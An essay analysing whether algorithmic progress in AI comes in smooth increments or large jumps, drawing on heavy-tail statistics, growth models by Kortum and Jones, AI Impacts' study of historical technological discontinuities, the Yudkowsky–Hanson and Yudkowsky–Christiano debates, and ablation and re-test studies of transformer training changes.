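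But companies are far from equal in size. One estimate puts the tail index of company size in the United States at 1.06. Gabaix showed that the variation of the total is the variation of one company times h, the square root of the sum of squared company shares. For the United States in 2008, h was 5.3%, so an economy with millions of companies varies about as much as one with 360 equal companies. That gives a variation of 0.63% a year, which is close to the real figure once ordinary amplification is included. He also found that shocks specific to the 100 largest companies could explain about a third of the fluctuations in American output.

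Gabaix's result about companies doesn't carry over directly to inventions, because an invention happens once, whereas a company is there every year. But the arithmetic of weights still applies. A long list of innovations doesn't guarantee a smooth trend, because smoothness depends on how many equal steps would vary as much as the unequal ones do.

### Heavy tails in money, thin tails in logs

The logs of Pareto-distributed multipliers follow a thin-tailed exponential distribution. If log gains were instead as heavy-tailed as the monetary values in the patent and licence data, the last row of the table would apply and smooth progress would be nearly impossible.

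To see why, let the multiplier G follow a Pareto distribution starting at 1x. The chance that it reaches at least g is g⁻ᵃ. The chance that its natural logarithm reaches at least x is then the chance that G reaches eˣ, which is

(eˣ)⁻ᵃ = e⁻ᵃˣ

Under this formula, each tenfold increase in the size of a gain makes it rarer by the same proportion, but in logs a 100x gain is only twice as large as a 10x gain. The mean log gain is 1/a and the mean square is 2/a², so R is √2 for every value of a, even when the average multiplier is infinite. With 100 steps expected, the total log gain varies by 14%, compared with 10% for equal steps.

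To see the contrast, we can read the same list of numbers first as profits in dollars and then as efficiency multipliers. The list gives the values of 100 inventions, spaced along a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 0.8, so the largest is 316 and the median is about 2.4.

| | Share of total profit | Share of total log gain |
|---|---|---|
| Largest invention | 30% | 5% |
| Top ten inventions | 71% | 32% |

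The same compression appears when a developer reinvests its savings. Amodei says companies use efficiency gains to train smarter models on the same or a larger budget. For a developer with budget B, a 1.2x gain is like receiving 0.2B of extra compute, and a 10x gain is like receiving 9B. The large gain therefore provides 45 times as much extra compute as the small one, but is only about 13 times as large in log terms. Progress will look more uneven to someone who judges inventions by their value to their owners than to someone who looks at the efficiency trend.

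None of this proves that real gains have thin-tailed logs. The Pareto form for multipliers is an assumption, and it doesn't fit the rates in the Amodei example, which are 3.7 gains a year of at least 1.2x and 0.7 a year of at least 2x. A Pareto distribution through those two points has a tail index of 3.3 and would produce a gain of 10x or more about once in 270 years, while the example has one every five years. So if 10x gains are that common, they don't come from the tail of the distribution that produces everyday improvements, and no amount of data on everyday improvements would predict them.

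Unusually good periods offer another clue to which case applies. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) presents a version of what probability theorists call the "principle of a single big jump". When two independent quantities with the same distribution have an unusually large sum, nearly all of it comes from one of them if the distribution is heavy-tailed, and about half comes from each if it is light-tailed. The exponential distribution is exactly on the border, where every split is equally likely. Log gains in AI progress are probably heavier-tailed than exponential if each of the best years rested on one invention, and probably thin-tailed if several decent ideas came together in those years.

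### When only the best idea counts

In the random-arrival model, every innovation adds to the earlier ones. That suits refinements that developers apply on top of an existing design, but it suits the transformer less well, because the transformer replaced the LSTM. Economists have studied pure replacement for decades.

In the model of Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, researchers draw possible production techniques at random, and a draw matters only if it beats the best technique found so far for a product. Each improvement therefore makes the next one harder to find, so research must keep growing just to produce improvements at a constant rate. Kortum, who had set out an earlier version in a working paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), wanted to explain why the number of American research scientists and engineers in industry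 had grown dramatically since the 1950s while the number of domestic patents stayed roughly flat and productivity rose slowly.

For productivity to grow at a constant rate as well, each success must be a constant percentage improvement on average. Kortum showed that this requires draws from a Pareto distribution. With such draws, if a new technique beats the current best, the chance that it is at least r times as good is r⁻ᵃ, no matter how good the current best is. The log of the improvement is therefore exponential with mean 1/a, as in the previous calculation, so the log steps are well behaved even when quality is very heavy-tailed.

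The best technique after K draws grows roughly as K^(1/a). With a = 0.5, doubling the number of draws quadruples the best result. With a = 2, quadrupling the best result takes sixteen times as many draws.

Progress in the best-idea model is smoother in the long run than in the random-arrival model. A lucky draw is harder to beat, so the next improvement takes longer, while an improvement is likely to come soon after a run of bad luck because the best result so far is easier to beat. These effects pull progress back toward its trend. Once the number of draws is large, the log of the best result varies around that trend by about 1.3 average steps, however long the process runs. In the random-arrival model with the same exponential steps, the typical deviation is 4.5 average steps by the time ten have arrived, and it keeps growing. In the best-idea model, extrapolating from a recent jump would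 overestimate progress over the next few years, because a quiet period usually follows.

Kortum assumed infinitely many products, each improving in random jumps, so that the economy as a whole would have no randomness. Random jumps don't average out this way in a field with one main product, such as large language models. The empirical record of Kortum's model is also mixed. When he chose parameters that matched the share of people working in research, industrial research accounted for only 10% to 20% of observed productivity growth.

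*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) avoids the strong assumption of a Pareto distribution. It treats ideas as recipes that combine ingredients. With N ingredients, each either included or left out, there are 2ᴺ possible recipes. If N grows exponentially, the number of recipes grows so fast that even a thin-tailed distribution of quality produces exponential growth.

After K draws from any continuous distribution, the chance that the next draw beats the best so far is about 1/K. If recipe quality follows an exponential distribution, the best recipe therefore improves in proportion to ln K. Since N ingredients give K = 2^N recipes, ln K is N × ln 2, so the improvement is proportional to the number of ingredients.

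New records then beat old ones by smaller percentages over time. With 20 ingredients there are about a million recipes, and a new best beats the old one by about 7% on average. With 40 ingredients there are about a trillion, and the average improvement is under 4%. As such a field ages, its steps become smaller and more numerous, so its progress becomes smoother.

Kortum's model has a constant flow of valuable new ideas, each large in percentage terms, while Jones's has a rapidly growing flow of small ones, and researchers can check which fits the data. Counts of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications all rose substantially, which Jones takes as support for his model. Kortum had found flat patent numbers, but he counted only domestic applications, in data that ended around 1990, and noted that total patents would have shown an upward trend. The evidence probably favors Jones,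 although the rise in patents could also mean that companies now patent a larger share of their inventions.

Neither economist tested his model on AI, where some improvements add to earlier ones and others replace them. Architectures are plausibly more like Kortum's records, and refinements more like the random arrivals. If so, the self-correcting property would apply to the rare large steps but not to the many small ones.

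### Why AI progress might be smooth

One common explanation for steady progress is that complex products have many parts. An airliner improves fairly steadily because separate teams work on its engines, wings and software at the same time, and good luck in one place offsets bad luck in another. AI models have fewer parts worth improving separately, since the basic network designs are quite uniform. The training process is more complex and includes the chips, the code that divides work among them, and many settings that engineers tune. In the random-arrival formula, however, extra parts smooth the trend only by adding steps. Ten components that each get one 1.2x gain a year produce the same variation as one component that gets ten. If one component accounts for most of the progress, Gabaix's arithmetic applies and the others hardly matter.

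Alternatively, every discovery may be small. Reaching 3.9x a year from 1.2x gains alone would take about 7.4 of them, and yearly variation would fall from 87% of the average to 37%. A yearly chart would still look uneven. Bringing the variation down to 10% would take a hundred equal gains a year of about 1.4% each. For small steps alone to explain a truly smooth yearly trend, they would therefore have to be much smaller than any improvement Amodei lists. This explanation might still be right, because large laboratories employ many researchers, each with a roughly independent chance of finding something, so the number of discoveries should rise with investment. Large discoveries may also tend to come early in a field's life, because people look for them first and there are more ways to find them by accident.

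Progress might also depend on something that changes slowly, such as what researchers know. People learn at fairly steady rates, and a discovery may not be possible until enough of them understand the ideas it builds on. Large steps would then arrive more regularly than if they came at random. If the 10x gains in the Amodei example came exactly every five years, the relative variation over ten years would fall from 28% to 14%, with no change in their size or number. This explanation is hard to test because nobody can measure a field's knowledge separately from its results.

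Clustering makes progress less smooth. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that progress comes in bursts, which would mean that smaller gains arrive together with larger ones. Suppose that each 10x gain in the example brought one of the 2x gains with it, and the remaining gains kept arriving at random. The average would stay at 3.9x a year, but yearly variation would rise from 87% to 105% of the average.

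## How often technologies have jumped off their trend

Nobody knows how often large steps arrive in AI, but one way to estimate the rate is to count large steps in the history of other technologies. The research group AI Impacts did this for building heights, explosives, Atlantic crossings and many other things in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The investigation was meant as a starting point for judging how likely AI is to jump ahead of its past trend.

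### Measuring a jump in years

The group calls such a leap a discontinuity and measures it by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. The researchers first collected inventions with a reputation for sudden change, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, from their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. For each one they chose a metric, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, and gathered its historical record. They then fitted a trend to past progress, usually a straight line or an exponential curve, and compared each new data point with the value expected from that trend.

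In their example, a metric stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, an invention raises it to 800. That 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump equals 95 years of progress.

The researchers counted jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and longer ones as large. A sparse or irregular record can produce an apparent jump by chance, so they called a jump robust only if they judged that the point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

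When jumps are measured in years of progress, fewer of them count in fast-moving fields. If the metric in the example had been rising by 20 units a year, the same invention would have been only five years early, too little to count. Algorithmic progress in AI is very fast. At the 2.7x a year that Ho and colleagues estimated, a 10x breakthrough equals about 2.3 years of progress, and an innovation would need a gain of about 20,000x to equal ten years. Even at Patel and Han's much slower rate of 1.57x a year, it would need about 90x. The historical count therefore covers leaps far larger than a 10x breakthrough, so it is not an estimate of how often 10x breakthroughs happen.

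### What the count found

The study covered 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of more than ten years. There were 88 such jumps, but only 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends.

| Event | Metric | Size of jump (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
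| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
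| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. On average, such jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend, or 16% on a logarithmic scale. In the trends with at least one such jump, the jumps accounted for 38%.

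Large jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.001 per trend per year, or about a 1% chance per decade. (This is the average of each trend's own rate. Pooling all the years gives about 0.0002, because some records include thousands of years with very few data points.) Still, about a third of the trends had a large jump at some point.

Katja Grace, who worked on the study, had expected fewer jumps because many of the first inventions people suggested turned out not to be jumps (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The team later found many jumps in places where it was not looking for them.

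### How the metric and the curve affect the result

AI Impacts picked trends it thought likely to contain jumps, so it describes its results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The bound is not strict, because some records cover short periods and may miss jumps outside them. The data also contain errors. Grace expects corrections to change many details, but she would be surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three.

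Jumps were much more common in trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. A feature can jump because someone decides to pay for it. The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, fired shells 25 miles high when the previous known record was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building until Germany wanted to frighten the Parisians. By contrast, AI developers work directly on training efficiency and save money with every gain, so it probably jumps less often than product features do.

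A technology can jump off its trend for only some uses, as the telegraph did for short messages. The first transatlantic cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, far faster than a ship, but a ship would have been faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

A jump can also come from smooth progress that crosses a threshold. The Wright brothers' first plane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, close to the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Planes then improved in speed and range, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when a plane first flew across nonstop. That plane was about four times as fast as the best liner.

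The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump depends most on the fitted curve. This British steamship seems to have weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, which put it 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the Royal Navy's largest warships, used as the comparison, had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, here the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbola fitted the past well but then failed completely, since by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

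### Four cases

**Nuclear weapons.** Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years this rating rose from around 0.5 to 2, and in 1945 the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. An exponential curve through these round figures makes the jump equal to about 5,600 years of earlier progress, not far from the study's 7,000, while a straight line gives about three million. The jump is enormous on either curve, but its exact length depends too much on the choice of curve to mean much.

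Grace lists several features that may explain the jump. Fission released a newly discovered form of energy far denser than chemical energy, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass, so a bomb with too little material does not work. Physicists also recognised the possibility late, when it was already worth a huge effort, and the Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. But nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect, though the evidence on cost is weak. Algorithmic progress is also about cost, so the cost comparison is the closer parallel.

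**High-temperature superconductors.** A superconductor loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. Scientists discovered the effect in 1911 in mercury, at 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and the record then rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year. Physicists understood a 1957 theory of superconductivity to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found that a ceramic, an unexpected kind of material, was a superconductor near that limit. A year later a related ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, worked above 90 kelvin, a jump equal to about 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

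The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, fourteen times as fast as before. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a jump is a reason to expect fast progress afterward, whereas Kortum's model of successive best ideas predicts a period of little progress.

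Part of the pattern may come from the method. Suppose the superconductor record had switched to the faster rate with no sudden step, and the next data point had come ten years later. The record would have gained 57 kelvin, or 139 years of progress at the old rate, and the method would have shown a jump of 129 years.

**Chess programs.** The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated the best programs from 1984 to 2018 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength from the results of games. The largest departure from the trend, around 2007, was equal to four or five years of progress at the earlier rate.

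AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate only a few years ahead of the trend in earlier contests. That trend covered just two years, so it is a poor basis for extrapolation. In a contest that improves quickly each year, an entry would also need an extraordinary result to be ten years early, so the lack of a ten-year jump doesn't rule out that AlexNet changed how the whole field worked.

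These were the only two AI trends in the study.

### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

The study did not cover Go, the board game in which AI had its most disputed jump. In October 2017, the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself, without records of human games. It became superhuman after three days and was stronger than every earlier version of AlphaGo.

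Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of a long argument with Hanson about "foom", an extremely rapid rise in an AI system's abilities. As he understood it, Hanson expected strong AI to need a great deal of accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many companies, which would stop one laboratory from pulling far ahead. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, yet it played better than its predecessors and had a simpler design. Yudkowsky also stressed that in about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human.

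Hanson answered that one large advance should hardly change an estimate of how AI advances are distributed, just as one large earthquake should hardly change the estimate for earthquakes. On Overcoming Bias, he wrote that a second large advance right after the first, or unusually unequal citations in machine learning, would be stronger evidence.

His analogy works best when there is plenty of data. Seismologists have records of many thousands of earthquakes, but in 2017 nobody had a comparable record of AI advances. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that advances like AlphaGo Zero come once in 20 years on average, and a 10% chance that they come once in five. If they arrive at random, a year with exactly one should raise the 10% to about 28%, and a second such year should raise it to about 57%. So one event can matter, but this calculation assumes that the forecaster chose Go in advance.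 People noticed Go because it had the most spectacular result among many areas of AI, and with enough areas, at least one will have a spectacular result in most years.

Hanson also questioned whether Go was the right kind of evidence. After the first AlphaGo, he wrote that single products often improve in lumps, while whole economies grow steadily because they combine so many products. A Go program is as narrow as a typical product, so a large gain there is not unusual. He invited his opponents to compile a dataset of software innovations and show that some part of AI deviates from the usual pattern. Replying to the AlphaGo Zero post, he compared the program to list sorting and linear regression, which are simple, general and far better than people at their tasks, yet have not brought general AI. He expected more such tools, but doubted that a few of them could do most of the work in an economy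 without complicated combinations.

Readers objected that AlphaGo Zero was not an isolated case, because neural networks had also transformed image recognition and Atari game playing. The objection is fair, but those results all grew out of deep learning, so they count for less than the same number of unrelated breakthroughs.

The size of the jump is also uncertain. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that amateur Go programs were gaining about one rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016 and the top-ranked player in 2017, about seven or eight years early. That is a large jump, but below the study's ten-year minimum.

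### Whether the transformer shows in text prediction

Yudkowsky had a similar argument about the transformer with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to improve fairly continuously. Christiano had written in a 2018 essay that past AI applications depended relatively little on key insights. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky listed counterexamples, including fission weapons, AlphaGo and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2. He added the transformer as the key to text prediction, with a question mark.

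Benchmark records give this last example little support. The usual measure is perplexity, where a score of 50 means that a model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 50 equally likely words. The best perplexity on the Penn Treebank benchmark fell fairly smoothly, at roughly the same rate, from at least 2014 through 2018, by which time the first transformer models had appeared. GPT-3, the much larger transformer that OpenAI released in 2020, was only about one or two years ahead of the trend.

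People who see a sharper break reply that perplexity is a poor guide to what a model can do. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and nobody had predicted from the perplexity trend when that ability would appear. Defenders of the smooth view answer that scores on many practical tasks closely track perplexity, and they ask critics to name measurable abilities that will jump. Both sides could be right, since a smooth average can hide sudden changes in particular abilities.

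Perplexity records have another weakness as evidence about algorithmic progress, because they combine better methods with more compute. A burst of better methods would be invisible if developers increased compute more slowly at the same time. Ho and colleagues tried to separate the two and found faster progress after 2017, but they estimate that the transformer's gain equals only about two years of average progress. A gain of that size would be hard to see in a noisy record if it spread through the leading models over a year or two. The transformer could therefore be the largest single innovation of its decade and still leave no obvious break in the perplexity trend.

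Christiano suggested tracking how fast the compute needed for a given task falls, which is what algorithmic progress means. Yudkowsky thought this would be worth measuring but not obviously relevant to anything important. He cares more about thresholds. He notes that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the pile was almost critical but produced little power.

Christiano thinks AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for Go, chess and shogi, broke the trend by less than Yudkowsky believes. He expects large gains mainly where little money has been spent before, as when Go passed from lone programmers to a large DeepMind team, and he expects developers to spend heavily on any technology close to general AI. This is a plausible reason to think large jumps will become rarer as investment grows. The historical study does not test this idea, and Grace lists the effect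 of effort on jumps among her open questions.

### What the record implies for general AI

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* applies this history to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks. It finds no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely for AGI than the "extremely low base rate for all technologies", though it treats the question as open. When AI Impacts wrote this, it had not yet completed the study and had verified only about five jumps.

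Most of the page examines arguments that AGI will be an exception. One is that humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees, though the two species separated recently in evolutionary terms. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for the things humans now excel at, such as science, so a sudden gain in them does not show that a deliberate effort would also progress suddenly. Another argument is that intelligence may rest on one simple algorithm that someone could discover in a single step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare. A third is that developers could copy the first AGI onto huge numbers of computers at once. AI Impacts replies that all software can be copied, and new copies usually replace programs that are only slightly worse.

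AlphaZero is also on the list, but the group had not investigated whether it was a jump in the ability to play many games with one system, or whether anyone had worked on that ability before. The group would raise its estimate if recent AI progress turned out to include a substantial jump on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is one later candidate for such a jump.

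Yudkowsky's main criticism of Christiano's essay applies here too. The essay treats smooth progress as the default, shows that each argument for a jump might fail, and then returns to the default. An essay that began by expecting jumps could dismiss the arguments for smoothness in the same way. The criticism is weaker against AI Impacts, which at least tried to measure the default. It found a rate of about 0.1% a year, which gives some support to the phrase "extremely low", but a technology that takes decades to develop has many years in which to jump.

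Critics also doubt that bridges and ships are relevant to AI. Whether an efficient algorithm for general intelligence exists is a fact about computation, and it doesn't depend on how smoothly bridges grew. Defenders answer that the record shows how progress usually works when many people are trying to improve something, and that computer science has mostly followed the same pattern. This makes the record a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing specific about AI. But the study includes only two AI trends, so evidence about AI itself should quickly outweigh it.

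## How much each change to language-model training contributed

Researchers can measure how much a component contributes to a modern language model by running an ablation, in which they remove the component or replace it with its older counterpart, then retrain the model with everything else unchanged. They compare how much compute the two versions need to reach the same performance. If the altered model needs 1.4 times as much compute as the original, the component has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.4x.

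### Taking a small transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues did this with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. They trained it on web text and scored it by its loss, the natural logarithm of its perplexity. They set the threshold at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every altered version could reach. This is a perplexity of about 200, so models at that threshold were still poor at predicting text.

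| Change | What it alters | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after it | Where the network rescales its internal values | 1.87x |
| AdamW instead of the older method SGD | How training adjusts the parameters | 1.67x |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | How the model represents word order | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | The nonlinear function inside each layer | 1.17x |
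| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | The formula for rescaling | 1.09x |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | How the size of the adjustments changes during training | Under 1.05x |

Each of these changes gives a gain of less than 2x. Estimates for the same change also vary. Earlier estimates for rotary encoding range from 1.1x to 1.7x, and Gundlach and colleagues expect its gain to depend on text length.

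The gains from individual changes also overlap, so multiplying them overstates the combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with 2017-style choices for the nonlinear function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the four individual gains predicts that the modern transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but in their main comparison it was only 1.33 times as efficient. With the switch from the LSTM included, the predicted gain is 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x.

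They explain this by analogy with a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Similarly, removing one modern component from a recipe may do more damage than removing all of them, so single ablations exaggerate each component's contribution.

It is unclear how far the measured gain falls short of the predicted 3.55x. The 1.33x estimate comes from curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to models of many sizes. When they compared individual training runs instead, the modern transformer was 2.7 times as efficient as the retro one, which is much closer to the prediction.

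Overlap also means that no change has a definite share of the progress. Suppose a recipe contains improvements A and B. Removing either one doubles the compute needed, but removing both multiplies it by 2.5 instead of 4. A developer who adopted A first would gain 1.25x from A and then 2x from B, so B would seem to account for 76% of the log gain. If the developer adopted B first, A would seem to account for 76%. Gundlach and colleagues divide the combined gain in proportion to the single log gains, which is a sensible convention, but a different one would give different shares.

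### The distance to 22,000x

Some improvements are hard to test in a tiny model, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research. The estimated gains were up to 2x from mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of the network for each piece of text, and about 1.6x from tokenizers, which split text into the pieces a model reads. Better datasets contributed an estimated gain of up to 3x.

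They consider the tokenizer and data figures highly uncertain and leave them out of their main totals. Byrnes thinks the tokenizer figure is too high, because it seems to come from a comparison with a tokenizer built from English text but used on many languages. He cites a benchmark in which GPT-2's tokenizer, from 2019, compressed text at most 15% less well than a recent one.

Multiplied together, these changes give a gain of about 76x, while Ho and colleagues estimated 22,000x. That leaves a factor of 290x unexplained, and on a log scale the known changes account for 43% of the total. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 compute levels, they account for 3,360x, which leaves 6.5x unexplained. On a log scale, 88% of that 3,360x gain comes from two changes whose advantage grows with compute.

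The 22,000x estimate is very uncertain. At the slow end of Ho and colleagues' interval, the compute needed halves every 14.3 months, which gives about 8.4 halvings in ten years and a total gain of about 340x. The small-scale tally is below even that, but the extrapolated tally is well inside the range, so the remaining 6.5x may not need an explanation. Researchers have still proposed several explanations, which imply quite different mixtures of small and large steps.

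### Better data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that what forecasters call algorithmic progress is largely better training data. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model that performs vastly better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 although its architecture and training setup are practically identical. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, supports the claim about architecture by comparing the reference code for the two model families. Qwen3's attention component differs from Llama's by two added and two changed lines, plus a switch that is off by default. Türkoğlu warns, however, that two lines can matter a lot in training.

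Millidge attributes the difference to datasets that are larger and much closer to what benchmarks test. He compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have drilled it for one exam since birth. As evidence of spending on data, he cites the labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, which each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI laboratories as far as he can tell. He says his argument rests on experience in the field and proposes testing it by training 2022 and 2025 recipes on both 2022 and 2025 data.

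Patel and Han ran a version of that test a year later, pairing each year's public recipe with the datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0x gain, and six years of better recipes gave a 3.7x gain.

They describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. Measured in compute, though, the gains overlap heavily. Multiplying them gives 44x, but the measured joint gain of 1.57x a year compounds to only 15x. Both findings can hold, since effects that add up in test scores need not multiply in compute. The joint gain is only 1.25 times the gain from data alone, so the 3.7x for recipes seems high at this scale.

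Better data may help the largest models less. Patel and Han note that a small model has little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a lot. A large model can absorb poorer text, and strict filtering would leave so little that the model would have to train on the same pages dozens of times. The measured benefit also depends on the tests. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, scored worse on the mostly multiple-choice questions than models trained on a much smaller set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

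Better data cannot explain much of the gap to 22,000x, as Byrnes points out. Ho and colleagues measured perplexity on fixed collections of text, where better training data help much less than on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Data better explain the fast progress that researchers find on benchmarks. Ho's post cites DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. But Ho is not sure that data can explain everything, because some studies tried to exclude models of this kind and still found very fast progress.

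### Byrnes's tally

Byrnes sorts progress in language models into five categories, only some of which reduce training compute.

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Transformer, mixture of experts, optimisers | The transformer, plus perhaps 10x since 2018 |
| Long context | Forms of attention that need less memory | Probably very important, no figure |
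| Optimisation for particular hardware | FlashAttention, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20x over a careless first version, then a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, synthetic text, filtering | Large on benchmarks, no general figure |
| Changes that efficiency does not capture | Training on human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | None |

Byrnes gets the 10x by multiplying rough estimates of 3x for mixture of experts, less than 1.5x for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and 2x for everything they did not examine. The product is about 9x, or roughly 30% a year. His first version put the total at 3x to 5x, and he raised it after readers objected. One reader listed more than a dozen techniques from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including an optimiser called Muon that the reader put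 at about 2x. A member of Gundlach's team replied that these techniques fall outside the period they studied, which ends in 2023.

Byrnes's tally is hard to reconcile with Amodei's guess of 4x a year. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counted repairs to chip utilisation as progress, and he also suggests that some hardware gains are counted twice. When engineers adapt training to a new chip that is faster at low-precision arithmetic, they may record a 1.3x improvement in their methods, while an outsider would record the same 1.3x as cheaper hardware.

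A reader collected utilisation figures that fit his suspicion. Large training runs between 2019 and 2025 reached 30% to 55% of their chips' theoretical speed, with no clear upward trend after 2022. A great deal of engineering can therefore go into keeping utilisation steady.

Amodei was describing the current rate, however, and one reader suggested that it has risen because many more people now work on the problem. Byrnes doubts this because the easiest improvements should have come first. Patel and Han's figure for public recipes, 3.7x over six years or 1.24x a year, is close to Byrnes's estimate. But like Byrnes, they worked from published recipes, while Amodei also knows about his company's unpublished improvements.

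### Improvements that nobody published

The gap could also consist of many small improvements that laboratories never described, or that nobody has tested since. About ten gains of 1.2x would make up a factor of 6.5x, and about 31 would make up 290x, if they did not overlap.

Developers differ in ways that public knowledge does not explain. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models from late 2022 to early 2025 and separated the effects of compute, release date and developer on scores in MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Between early 2023 and late 2024, progress shared by all developers was equivalent to a 7.5x increase in compute. Differences between developers explained 14% to 18% of the variation in performance. After accounting for compute, release date and developer, a model at the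 90th percentile still used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

This is weak evidence for a long tail of secret methods. The 41x figure is affected by errors in the compute figures and by models that specialise in particular subjects. Microsoft's estimated advantage over small developers was 60x, while DeepSeek's was 2.3x. Microsoft's small Phi models, which Millidge cites as an example of gains at a fixed amount of compute, learned partly from synthetic text, so much of Microsoft's advantage may come from its data. A regression of this kind also can't show whether a developer's advantage comes from one large improvement or many small ones.

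### Most published changes fail a re-test

Re-tests of published ideas give some sense of how many small improvements there are to find. In the best-known one, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues, mostly at Google, rebuilt dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in a single codebase. They compared each with a standard model of 223 million parameters on several language tasks and on English-to-German translation.

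Narang and colleagues found that most of the changes they tested did not meaningfully improve performance. Those that did were mostly small changes (a different nonlinear function or form of normalisation), changes that made the model larger or slower, or changes from researchers who had worked in the same codebase. Narang and colleagues suspect that many reported gains depend on details of the implementation. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the reimplementations, and all six who replied confirmed that they were correct.

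Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with 19 newer changes and models of 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the unmodified model three times to measure how much its score varies by chance, then scored every version on 12 benchmarks. Six changes appeared to help. But with 19 tests, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, and only two passed a stricter threshold that corrects for this. The better of the two, Softpick, which ignores words that receive less than average attention, raised the average score from 48.3% to 49.2%. With the other, HybridNorm, training broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

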